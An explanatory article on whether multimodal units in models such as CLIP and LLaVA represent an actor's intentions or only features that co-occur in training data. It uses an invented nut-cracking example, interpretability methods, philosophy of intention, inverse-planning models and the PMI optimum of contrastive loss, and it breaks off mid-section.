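# Do multimodal AI models encode intentions, or only what tends to occur together?

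## What are multimodal units, and what is disputed about them?

A multimodal unit is an element of an artificial neural network that responds to the same content in more than one modality, such as a photograph of a dog, the sound of barking and the written word "dog". A unit can be anything in the network whose activity researchers can measure, such as a single neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information from one part of the input to another), or a direction in the space of the network's activations (the intermediate numbers its layers compute). Researchers at OpenAI described multimodal units in an image model in 2021, and others have since found them in language models that accept pictures. Most known units respond to people, objects and topics. Units that respond to actions are harder to interpret because people mostly act for a reason, so a unit that responds to an action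 in several modalities may be responding to the reason, or to the sights, sounds and words that usually accompany the action.

Suppose a hypothetical unit in some model responds to a silent video of a woman cracking a walnut, to the sound of the crack alone, and to the words "to eat the nut". On the goal reading, the unit represents what the woman is trying to bring about, which could be her goal in the narrow sense (the immediate outcome of an opened nut) or her intention (the further purpose of eating it). On the co-occurrence reading, the unit responds to features that often appeared together in the training data, such as hands, shells, nutcrackers, a sharp crack, and captions with "eat" and "nut" in them, and does not represent what the woman wants.

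Both readings predict all three responses, but unusual cases might distinguish between them. A factory worker who cracks walnuts to test a nutcracker and then throws them away supplies every familiar cue without planning to eat them. A child who squeezes a walnut in a door hinge but fails to break it still has the goal. What one means by encoding an intention determines which of these cases a unit would have to track. Neuroscientists have had much the same argument about mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches one.

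### How the models take in pictures, sound and words

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, is the best-known contrastive model. It has one network for images and one for text. Training adjusts both so that an image's vector is similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to those of other images' captions. The two networks interact only through these output vectors. Researchers can look for multimodal units in the output vectors or in the late layers of the image network, where some neurons respond to words that appear inside pictures. The training objective has no explicit term for purposes, though captions sometimes mention them.

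A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. A visual encoder splits the image into patches and extracts features from them, a projection layer converts those features into the format of word vectors, and a language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the prompt. LLaVA, a small open VLM used in much of this research, uses CLIP's image encoder. The units researchers study are mostly in the language model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the sequence separately, so the same neuron receives image patches at some positions and words at others.

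An audio-visual language model adds an audio encoder, so it takes in sound as well as video frames and words. The nut unit would fit best in this kind of model, because a VLM with no audio input cannot respond to the sound of the crack. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts from a VLM, takes camera images and an instruction such as "crack the nut", and outputs robot movements. Its units can be in the language model or in the part that generates the movements, and the goal in question is the robot's.

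### The first multimodal neurons

In 2005 neuroscientists reported single cells in the human brain that responded to one particular person. A famous example responded to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond in a similar way. One of them responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". To work out what a neuron responds to, they looked at the dataset images that activated it most, generated images to increase its activity, and tested it on pictures of English words. They judged 76 percent of a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer to be interpretable.

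The neurons' weaker responses are more informative here than their strongest ones. A Barack Obama neuron also fires, less strongly, for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for "morning" fires for breakfast. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand for a Donald Trump neuron. When activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 percent of the images were related to Trump. Images with lower activation included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The team concluded that the neuron's response follows an informal sense of how associated people are with one another. They preferred to think of these neurons as "something like the visual version of a topic feature", which groups things as a model of word meanings would, and they warned that the term "concept neurons" invites over-interpretation. Their view is fairly close to the co-occurrence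 reading, at least for people and themes.

Among CLIP's units, emotion neurons come closest to representing an actor's mental states. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and other emotion neurons respond to body language in humans and animals. Goh and colleagues hold that these neurons "simply respond to cues associated with an emotion" and need not correspond to what anyone in the picture feels. The same caution applies to intentions. Cracking a nut is a cue for wanting to eat it, roughly as a smile is a cue for happiness, and a unit can respond to either cue without encoding the mental state behind it.

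Written words strongly influence how CLIP classifies images. When the team laid the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5 percent confidence. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's own account of the work, describes a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". By forcing this neuron to fire, the researchers got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank. A unit's response to the phrase "to eat the nut" is therefore weak evidence by itself that the unit has anything to do with a purpose.

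### Neurons that turn images into words

CLIP learns from pictures and captions together, so some overlap between the two is expected. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) examined a setting where overlap was much less expected. The researchers connected BEIT, an image encoder trained without language, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, using a single linear layer trained on captioned images. When they converted the layer's output vectors to the nearest words, the vectors matched the image content no better than random ones did. The translation from image to word therefore had to happen inside GPT-J, among its neurons.

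To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each neuron a score g = Z · ∂y/∂Z for each caption word, where Z is the neuron's output and y is the value the model assigns to the word before converting it to a probability. The score is high when the neuron is active and a change in its activity would change the word's chances. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, is active on the part of an image that shows a horse, and makes words such as "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely.

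They then used ablation, which means switching units off to see what the model can no longer do. Switching off up to 6,400 random units left the probability of the caption word largely unchanged, while switching off the same number of top-scoring units cut it by 80 percent on average. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 such units each, so 6,400 is about 1.4 percent of them. This is good evidence that the model relies on the top-scoring units to name what is in the picture, but much weaker evidence of what a unit stands for. Switching off the nut unit might well make "eat" less likely in a caption, whichever reading is correct.

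These tests always used the first noun in the caption as the caption word. In a caption like "a man riding a horse", that word is "man", so the tests did not count "riding". The horse unit does promote "ridden" and "racing", but most likely because these words often appear in the same sentences as horses.

Pan and colleagues also searched for these neurons in LLaVA and another VLM, InstructBLIP, with a simpler score, which multiplies the neuron's activation by how much its output weights promote a given word. Their neurons sat mostly in the higher layers, whereas Schwettmann's team had found most of theirs in layers 5 to 10 of 28. The models and the scores both differ, so the two results need not conflict. Pan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the image patches before passing them on, and report that their neurons are invariant to position. This is useful in a unit for "horse" but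 would be a concern in a unit for an action, since the same hand, nut and nutcracker can make a different action when arranged differently. They, too, analysed only nouns, because some of the words a model produces are hard to make out from the image alone, and words for purposes are a good example.

### Sorting neurons and splitting them into features

By 2025 researchers had moved from finding individual multimodal neurons to counting them across a model. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran about 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5. They kept the 50 samples that most activated each of the model's 352,256 feed-forward neurons. A sample counted as multimodal if enough image patches and enough words passed a threshold. By this measure, about 5.5 percent of the neurons had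 a probability above 80 percent of being multimodal, compared with 5.4 percent for purely visual neurons and 14.2 percent for purely textual ones. Many of the rest were mixtures. Multimodal neurons were more common in the high layers.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote a short explanation of each sampled neuron, and Xu and colleagues tested how well the neuron's activity could be predicted from it. For multimodal neurons the correlation was low, at 0.235. In one check, GPT-4o mislabeled a neuron as "things related to indoor settings or rooms" when it saw only the five plain images that had activated the neuron. When it saw versions that marked where the neuron was active, it changed the label to lamps. Lamps are mostly found in rooms, so GPT-4o could not tell from the plain images which of the two the neuron responded to.

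Single neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. A model can also carry information that no single neuron represents. For example, CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron. To address this problem, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the simplest version, the encoder turns an activation vector v into feature values φ, the decoder turns φ back into an approximation v̂, and training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ‖₁. The first term penalises differences between v and v̂, and the second penalises the use of many features. An SAE can produce features that are much easier to label than neurons, but it can't show that the labels are correct, because neither term measures meaning.

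Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), compared SAE features with CLIP's original neurons. They scored each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, and in a survey people's judgements agreed with the score 82.8 percent of the time. In the CLIP layers they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The score suits units for things that look alike, such as parrots or koalas. The goal reading depends on units like one for "getting at food", active for a walnut, a tin and an orange, which would probably score low because the pictures look so different.

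The same team used SAE features for steering, which means changing a model's activations in a chosen direction to see how its output changes. By fixing the value of one feature in LLaVA's image encoder, without changing the language model, they could insert the feature's concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but it is less certain that the model uses that direction in the same way under ordinary conditions, because the forced values are often extreme. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, for example, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) set their chosen features to nearly 20 times the average activation.

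In two studies, only a minority of SAE features were multimodal. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) reports that most features in CLIP and three similar models are active mainly for images or mainly for text, with links between pairs of features that are active together. Lanza and colleagues examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE on LLaVA-NeXT-8B and labelled 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. They counted a feature as multimodal if the description of its images was similar enough to the description of its texts. A looser similarity threshold raises the multimodal count to 223, and a stricter one lowers it to 23.

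Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, offer a reason for the low numbers in CLIP-type models: the same concept can lie along different directions for images and for text, and an SAE then assigns it two features. For baseball, for example, an image feature and a text feature clearly belong together but point in noticeably different directions. Lee and colleagues matched features by comparing how strongly each was active on the same image-caption pairs. This is a reasonable way to match pictures of baseball with the word "baseball", but using it on the nut unit would mean assuming what is in dispute, since a picture of cracking and the words "to eat" would count as one concept simply because they occur together.

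Another problem is that features can respond to an object's surroundings as well as the object. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) shows an SAE feature in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open VLM, that is active on both a park bench and the grass around it. Adding a training penalty that ties each feature to one coherent region of the image improves the fit between features and objects, but a purpose has no region of its own. Liao and colleagues mention "throwing" as a possible concept, though they ground it in visual cues such as body parts, and therefore in how the movement looks.

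### Few actions, and hardly any purposes

Goh and colleagues sorted CLIP's neurons into families that include regions, people, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands and colours, but none for actions. Lanza and colleagues used six categories for visual concepts: scene, object, part, material, texture and colour. Both studies from 2023 kept only nouns, and a procedure that discards verbs cannot find units for actions, so the gap is at least partly due to method.

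Xu and colleagues report the clearest exceptions. One of their multimodal neurons is active on patches that show zebras and on the words "walking", "running", "interacting" and "standing". Another responds to "drinking", "standing" and "walking", and to patches that show birds and people. Standing zebras and running zebras have different goals, so the first neuron looks more like a unit for what animals do in pictures than one for any goal. "Drinking" is more interesting because it names an action with an obvious purpose. But a bird with its beak in the water is also easy to recognise visually, so the second neuron may be responding to how drinking looks rather than to its purpose.

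To study purposes more directly, researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read a property out of a model's activations. If a probe on LLaVA's activations could distinguish videos of people cracking nuts to eat them from videos of people cracking nuts to test a tool, the activations would contain information that separates the two groups. However, the probe might be using a dinner table in the background, and the model might not use the information at all.

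Activation patching partly addresses the second problem. The researcher copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another and checks which behaviour carries over. Suppose the researcher copies the nut unit's activity from the cracking video into a run on a video of someone polishing a walnut, and the model's answer to "Why is she doing this?" changes to "to eat it". The unit then plays a causal part in the answer, but the result doesn't show exactly what information was transferred, because the two videos differ in the movement, the sound and the broken shell as well as in the purpose. Patching can isolate the purpose only if the videos differ in nothing else, and such videos are hard to find.

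## What would count as encoding an intention?

A video of a woman cracking a walnut contains at least four things a unit could track. The kinematics are the physical form of the movement, here a hand closing around two metal levers. The action type is cracking a nut, the goal is an opened nut, and the intention is to eat it. Most footage of nut-cracking contains all four.

Kinematics, action type, immediate goal and intention can each change while others stay the same. Squeezing a garlic press has nearly the same kinematics as squeezing a nutcracker but is a different type of action. If the woman uses a hammer instead, the kinematics change but she is still cracking a nut. If she pries the shell open with a knife, the action type changes too, but she still has the goal of opening the nut. If she takes a nut that someone else has shelled, she no longer has that goal but still intends to eat.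 The factory worker who cracks walnuts to test a nutcracker has the same movement, action type and immediate goal as the woman using a nutcracker, but a different intention.

Philosophers also distinguish having a goal from intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action places goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, on a lower level than intentional action. A unit could therefore encode goals without encoding intentions, which would support only a weaker form of the goal reading.

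### One movement, several descriptions

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) introduces intention under three heads: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. The nut unit concerns the third, since "to eat the nut" gives the woman's reason for cracking it. Anscombe also held that an action is intentional only under a description. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) illustrates this with someone who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee. The movement is intentional when described as reaching for the book, but not when described as knocking over the cup. Similarly, the woman's squeeze opens a walnut, makes a loud noise and scatters shell on the carpet, but she probably intends only to open the walnut.

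This makes co-occurrence a poor guide to intention, because noise and bits of shell accompany cracked nuts more reliably than eating does. Knowing about a side effect also doesn't make it a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. On this account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally but does not intend to harm them. If the woman cracking the nut knows that the noise will wake a baby, a unit that encodes her intention should likewise respond to "to eat the nut" but not to "to wake the baby".

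Asking "Why?" picks out the descriptions of an action that matter. Someone squeezes to crack a nut's shell, cracks the shell to get at the kernel, and gets at the kernel to eat it. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, notes that this order reverses the agent's reasoning, which runs from the end to the means. A unit that encodes the intention has to depend on the final goal, here eating, which a short clip usually leaves out.

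Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* argues that intentions shouldn't be reduced to desires and beliefs because people are "planning creatures" who decide in advance what to do. A guest may want a walnut but not intend to eat one because she is saving her appetite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Bratman's theory, an intention controls conduct, tends to persist without reconsideration, and guides further reasoning about how to carry it out. If the woman puts down the nutcracker to answer the phone, she still intends to eat the nut, so a unit for her intention should stay active during the call. It should also affect what the model expects her to do next, such as picking the kernel out of the shell. A unit that is active only while the shell breaks is more likely to track the breaking than her intention.

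Some philosophers who follow Anscombe deny that intentions are mental states. They think intending to eat the nut consists in already being on the way to eating it. This disagreement makes little difference to what an observer has to represent, because on both views the observer must represent cracking the nut as a means to eating it.

### How people judge intentions

Researchers need labelled videos to test a unit, and the labels usually come from ordinary viewers. Malle and Knobe (2001) put aside what intentions ultimately are and study how people use the concept to interpret the behaviour of others, which a model also has to do when it processes a video. Bridewell describes their earlier experiments, which found that people expect an intentional action to involve skill and awareness. In Bridewell's example, a beginner at darts aims at the bullseye three times, hits it once and then misses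 twice. The beginner intended to hit it, but the hit looks like luck rather than skill.

In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar repeated one of these experiments with 46 and then 817 participants. Raters again agreed closely with one another, and giving them a definition of "intentional" made no detectable difference. This gives some support to using viewers' labels, but the wording of the question matters. *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* (Knobe and Burra, 2006) reports that people apply the word "intention" according to what they believe was in the agent's mind, whereas their use of "intentionally" depends partly on whether they think the behaviour was good or bad. It is therefore safer to ask viewers what the woman's intention was than whether she cracked the nut intentionally, because a unit that matches answers to the second question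 might be tracking moral approval.

### Information, use and error

A unit can match the labels without representing the intention. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when part of a model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding developed these criteria for language models but meant them to apply to neural networks more widely. They are building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

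Information is the easiest of the three to measure. If Z is the actor's intention and h is the unit's activity, h carries I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) bits of information about Z, where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the intention before observing the unit and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty after. Suppose 80 percent of the clips in a set show people cracking nuts to eat them and 20 percent show people testing a tool. H(Z) is then about 0.72 bits, and a unit that separated the two groups perfectly would carry all 0.72. If a probe can predict the intention in new clips from the unit's activity, the unit carries at least some information about it.

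In ordinary footage, the nut unit would probably pass this test, but so would a unit that responds to dinner tables. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains the underlying idea with smoke, which carries information about fire but doesn't represent it until someone uses the connection.

To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about one property and leaves the rest roughly intact. If the model relies on that property, its output should get worse in an expected way. For example, a language model might have to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move the model from near-certainty about "is" towards an even split between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not count. A similar intervention on the nut unit should make the model unsure whether the woman is going to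 eat the nut or is testing the tool, but still able to name the walnut, the hand and the cracking sound. The ablation experiments on GPT-J had no such control.

The most important criterion for the dispute is error. Suppose the nut unit responds strongly when the factory worker cracks a walnut to test a nutcracker. This response is a mistake if the unit represents the intention to eat, but not if it represents nuts, shells and cracking sounds, which are all present. Harding's test for error is to correct the unit and see whether the output improves. If the model's output is that the worker is about to eat the nut, the researcher lowers the unit's activation to a level typical of tool tests and holds everything else steady. If the output changes to say that he is testing the nutcracker, the unit was probably misrepresenting his intention. If the output also no longer mentions the walnut, the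 researcher has more likely removed a cue.

Some philosophers doubt that misrepresentation belongs on the list. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes criteria close to information and use, but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing and that a test for representation doesn't need them. That may be right for a general account, but there is still a good practical reason to look at errors in the case of the nut unit, because the two readings differ on which responses are errors.

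Even together, the three criteria might not determine what a unit represents. If two properties always occur together in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the model represents. One remedy is to test the model on inputs that have one property but not the other. For nut-cracking, this requires an account of how an observer's judgement of the intention should change between scenes.

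### Working backwards from action to goal

Psychologists have had their own version of the dispute between goals and cues. Baker (2008), in *Theory-Based Social Goal Inference*, contrasts theory-based accounts, in which observers reason with a model of the agent's mind, with accounts in which they respond to cues in the movement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, work out the first kind mathematically. An observer who knows how a sensible agent would pursue each possible goal can run that knowledge in reverse and ask which goal best explains what the agent did. In a simplified form,

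P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal).

The last term, the prior, is how probable each goal is before the observer sees the action. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. "Goal" means any aim here, including the intention in the nut example.

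Suppose the woman has only two possible aims, to eat the nut or to demonstrate the nutcracker, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. If there are no shelled nuts around, she has to crack one in either case, so let the likelihood of cracking be 0.9 for both. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.72 and 0.18. The probability of "eat" is then 0.72/0.90 = 0.8, the same as before, so the observer learns nothing about her aim from seeing her crack the nut.

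With a bowl of shelled walnuts within her reach, she would probably take one of those if she wanted to eat, so the likelihood of cracking under "eat" drops to 0.1. It stays at 0.9 under "demonstrate", because shelled nuts can't be used to show how a nutcracker works. The products become 0.08 and 0.18, and the probability of "eat" falls to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Because more food is in view, a unit that tracks food associations should become more active, while one that tracks the intention to eat should become less active.

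The likelihood is low because we assume that people avoid needless effort. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe the idea that agents maximise rewards and minimise costs as a long-standing principle in theories of how people understand one another. The likelihood is 0.1 rather than zero because the principle has exceptions, such as someone who enjoys cracking nuts or prefers them fresh.

The example also assumes the bowl does not change the prior. In Baker and colleagues' full equation, the prior depends on the environment, so a bowl of nuts could make eating more probable before anyone moves. The effect would have to be large to cancel the result. Cracking is one-ninth as likely under "eat" as under "demonstrate", so the bowl would have to raise the prior for "eat" from 0.8 to about 0.97 to keep its final probability at 0.8.

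Baker and colleagues tested the theory by showing people animations of small circles moving through mazes. Their model treats the agent as a planner that usually, but not always, takes the shortest route to its goal. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a circle head for one of three marked places and rated how likely each was to be its goal. Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap, which offered a shortcut to one of the places, B. When the circle went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated B less likely than when the wall was solid. The unused gap plays the same role as the bowl of shelled nuts.

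A much simpler rule did almost as well: the goal is probably whatever the agent has most recently moved towards. Across 99 animations, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model. The main differences came from mazes with a gap, at moments when the latest steps fitted A and B equally well. In one such case, participants remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal probability. A test on ordinary nut-cracking videos could have the same weakness, because a model that tracks cues and a model that tracks intentions could produce the same answer on nearly every clip.

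The accounts are easier to tell apart when people predict what an agent will do somewhere new. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already applied the framework to new situations and changed constraints in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). In the third experiment of the 2009 paper, 23 participants saw an agent's earlier journeys and then judged which of two routes it would take from another starting point. Their judgements correlated at 0.96 with an inverse-planning model that allowed for intermediate goals, and at 0.54 with an extension of the simple rule.

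These results are about people, and a good fit does not prove that the brain carries out this calculation. Similarly, if a unit's activity fell when the bowl appeared, that would be evidence against the unit simply tracking food, but the model might still have learned the pattern from enough similar scenes.

The maze model also leaves out beliefs, since it assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. Suppose the shelled nuts are on a shelf behind the woman, visible to the camera but not to her. If she doesn't know about them, they give her no reason to stop cracking, and "eat" should stay near 0.8. A unit that fell anyway would be responding to how efficient the action is, regardless of what she knows.

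### Where the two readings disagree

The table compares a unit for the actor's intention to eat with a unit for the familiar sights and sounds of nut-eating.

| Case | Unit for the intention to eat | Unit for familiar cues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed: a hungry child squeezes a walnut in a door hinge, but it doesn't break | Active | Weaker, because the nutcracker, the crack and the kernel are missing |
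| Accidental: a man steps on a walnut in the dark and breaks it | Inactive | Active, because the crack, the shell and the kernel are present |
| Hidden: something blocks the view and the sound just before the shell breaks | Still active if earlier events made the purpose clear | Weaker, because fewer cues remain |
| Unusual means: a hungry man opens a walnut in a carpenter's vice | Active | Weaker, because a vice rarely appears with food |
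| Unusual purpose: a factory worker tests a nutcracker on a walnut | Inactive or weak | Active |
| Unused shortcut: the woman cracks a nut with shelled ones in reach | Weaker than without the bowl | Stronger than without the bowl |
| Unseen shortcut: the shelled nuts are behind her | About the same as without the bowl | Stronger than without the bowl |

Unlike a unit for the intention to eat, a unit for the narrower goal of opening the nut should be active for the factory worker, who wants the shell to break, and its activity should not fall when the bowl of shelled nuts appears. Researchers who test only for the intention to eat could mistake such a unit for one that merely tracks cues.

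Failed and hidden actions are weaker evidence than they seem. Training data includes videos of people struggling with walnuts, often with captions such as "trying to open a walnut", so effort may be a familiar cue. The child's hand and the unbroken nut could keep a cue unit fairly active. For hidden actions, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe note in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* that infants and adults can infer goals from incomplete behaviour, but a unit might also fill in a missing crack because a crack usually comes next. The accident and the shortcut are harder to explain this way, because in those cases a cue unit should respond more strongly where an intention unit should respond less.

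Some accidents are less clear than stepping on a nut because an intention causes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice, but whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes unintentionally. Similarly, if the woman is so eager to eat that she fumbles and drops the nutcracker on the walnut, a unit that encodes her intention should be active even though the crack is an accident. A clean test would therefore use accidents in which nobody wanted the nut open.

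One wrong response wouldn't rule out that a unit represents intentions. A model can misjudge what the factory worker intends, as a person might, and a unit that represents intentions would then respond to the wrong one. The model's prediction of what he will do next can help identify such cases. If the unit is active and the model also predicts that he will put the kernel in his mouth, the unit may represent a mistaken inference about his intention. If the unit is equally active when the model correctly predicts that he will throw the nut away, it is probably tracking something else.

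### Whose intention?

Representing the woman's intention is different from having an intention. Thompson explains the difference with Anscombe's example of a man shopping from a list and a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. If the nut unit represents an intention at all, it is like the detective's list, because it should change when the woman turns out to be testing the tool. A robot with the goal of opening the nut should instead respond to an unbroken shell by squeezing again.

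People also mean much more by intending than pursuing a goal. Bridewell compared AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Se-dol at the board game Go, with a list of what intentions do for people. In his brief and informal assessment, AlphaGo has the skill to carry out its moves and can report which move it is making. But it doesn't commit to future actions or keep the results of its deliberation for later, so it lacks the planning side of intention that Bratman emphasises.

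Steering could help show whose aim a unit concerns. If raising the unit's activation makes a model describe the woman as wanting to eat, the unit affects what the model attributes to her. If it makes a robot reach for the nutcracker, the unit affects the robot's own behaviour. A robot that learned by imitating people might use the same unit for both.

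## Can learning from co-occurrence alone produce units that seem to track goals?

If the nut unit belongs to a contrastive model such as CLIP, it must have learned its responses from what appears together in the training pairs. The training loss determines quite precisely which statistic the model should learn.

### The similarity score that training favours

Suppose a contrastive model trains on video clips and captions. It takes a batch of N pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), where each x is a clip and each y is its caption, and computes a score g(x, y) for every combination. In CLIP, g is the dot product of the two vectors divided by a temperature, a number that training also adjusts. For clip i, the loss is

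−ln [ exp g(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp g(xᵢ, yₖ) ].

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption among the N captions in the batch, so the loss is small when the right caption scores well above the others. CLIP averages this loss over all the clips, does the same for picking the right clip for each caption, and takes the mean of the two averages. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, call this the symmetric InfoNCE loss. Restating an earlier result, they show that the best possible score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the clip and the caption, plus a constant:

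g(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant.

PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. It is zero when they are independent and positive when they tend to appear together.

The derivation starts from a very large batch. The sum in the loss then becomes N times Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp g(x, y) over all captions, weighted by how common each caption is. Now define

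q(y | x) = p(y) exp g(x, y) / Z(x).

These values are positive and add up to 1 over all captions, so q is a probability distribution. It amounts to the model's guess about the caption, given the clip. The loss for a pair can be rewritten as −ln [q(y | x) / p(y)] + ln N. Training can't change p(y) or N, so the only way to lower the average loss is to lower the average of −ln q(y | x). That average is lowest when q matches the true distribution p(y | x). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

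g(x, y) = ln [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + ln Z(x).

Since p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x), the first term on the right is the PMI. The second term may depend on the clip. The other half of the loss, in which the model picks a clip for each caption, gives the same equation but with a second term that depends only on the caption. Both equations can hold only if the second term is the same for every clip and caption.

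*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) also derives the result from a related loss that is easier to picture. The model sees a clip and a caption and must decide whether they are a real pair or a random one. If real and random pairs are equally common, the odds that the pair is real are p(x, y) to p(x)p(y), and the logarithm of these odds is the PMI.

According to Uesaka and colleagues, a real model may miss this optimum because the optimisation can settle on a worse solution, and because a dot product of two vectors may be too simple to reproduce every PMI value. They also prove that, under some conditions, a linear classifier on the image vectors of an optimal model comes close to the best classifier possible. One condition is that the captions for a label carry little information about the image beyond the label itself. A classifier could thus do very well at labelling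 clips as "eating" even if the model had learned only PMI.

### A thousand clips

An invented example illustrates this for the nut unit. In a set of 1,000 clips, 50 show nut-cracking, 60 contain a cracking sound, and 40 have both. By chance, we would expect both in 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 of the clips, or three clips. The PMI of nut-cracking and the sound is therefore ln(0.04/0.003), or about 2.6. Captions mention eating in 80 clips, 30 of which show nut-cracking, so the PMI of nut-cracking and "eating" is ln(0.03/(0.05 × 0.08)), or about 2.0.

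Suppose also that 20 captions mention testing, and that 4 of these belong to nut-cracking clips. Five of the nut-cracking clips were filmed at a factory bench: the four with "testing" in their captions and one with "eating".

| In the clip | In the caption | Clips with both | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut-cracking (50 clips) | "eating" (80 clips) | 30 | 2.0 |
| Nut-cracking (50 clips) | "testing" (20 clips) | 4 | 1.4 |
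| Nut-cracking at a bench (5 clips) | "eating" (80 clips) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nut-cracking at a bench (5 clips) | "testing" (20 clips) | 4 | 3.7 |

A unit that responds to nut-cracking and fits the first two rows scores "eating" higher than "testing", at 2.0 to 1.4. It still scores "eating" higher when the factory worker cracks a walnut to test the tool, because the clip shows nut-cracking. His purpose can't change the scores, which come from counts over earlier clips. The constant in the formula doesn't change which score is higher, because it raises both equally.

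A more capable model would do better, because PMI in the theorem concerns whole clips and whole captions. An optimal model therefore takes the bench into account and favours "testing" by 3.7 to 0.9. It gets the factory worker right without representing what he wants, because it has learned that benches go with testing. If he eats walnuts at the same bench during his lunch break, the model will probably still favour "testing". If he tests the nutcracker at his kitchen table, it will probably favour "eating". A bowl of shelled walnuts on the table would push the model further towards "eating", but would push an observer who reasons by inverse planning away from "eating".

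The nut unit involves sight, sound and words. Developers often extend CLIP to three modalities like these by scoring each pair separately and adding the scores. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that such a model can match the statistics of every pair but not every pattern that involves all three modalities, however large its encoders are.

Suppose a factory tests nutcrackers on walnuts, which should break, and on steel balls, which should not. A crack means success with a walnut and a broken tool with a steel ball. If all four combinations of object and sound are equally common, seeing a walnut doesn't make the caption "it worked" any more likely, and neither does hearing a crack. Every pairwise PMI is zero, yet the object and the sound together determine whether the worker got what he wanted. A model that adds up pairwise scores can't learn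 this. Stuart and Wolf show that a model can learn it if it multiplies the three vectors element by element and adds up the products with learned weights. Their theorems concern what a model could represent with unlimited data, so they don't show what a model would learn in practice.

### How training data shape CLIP

These results are about ideal learners. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) examines whether co-occurrence affects real ones. Qu and Xie counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. They kept the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times and calculated the PMI of every pair of these words. They then tested CLIP models that other researchers had trained on this dataset.

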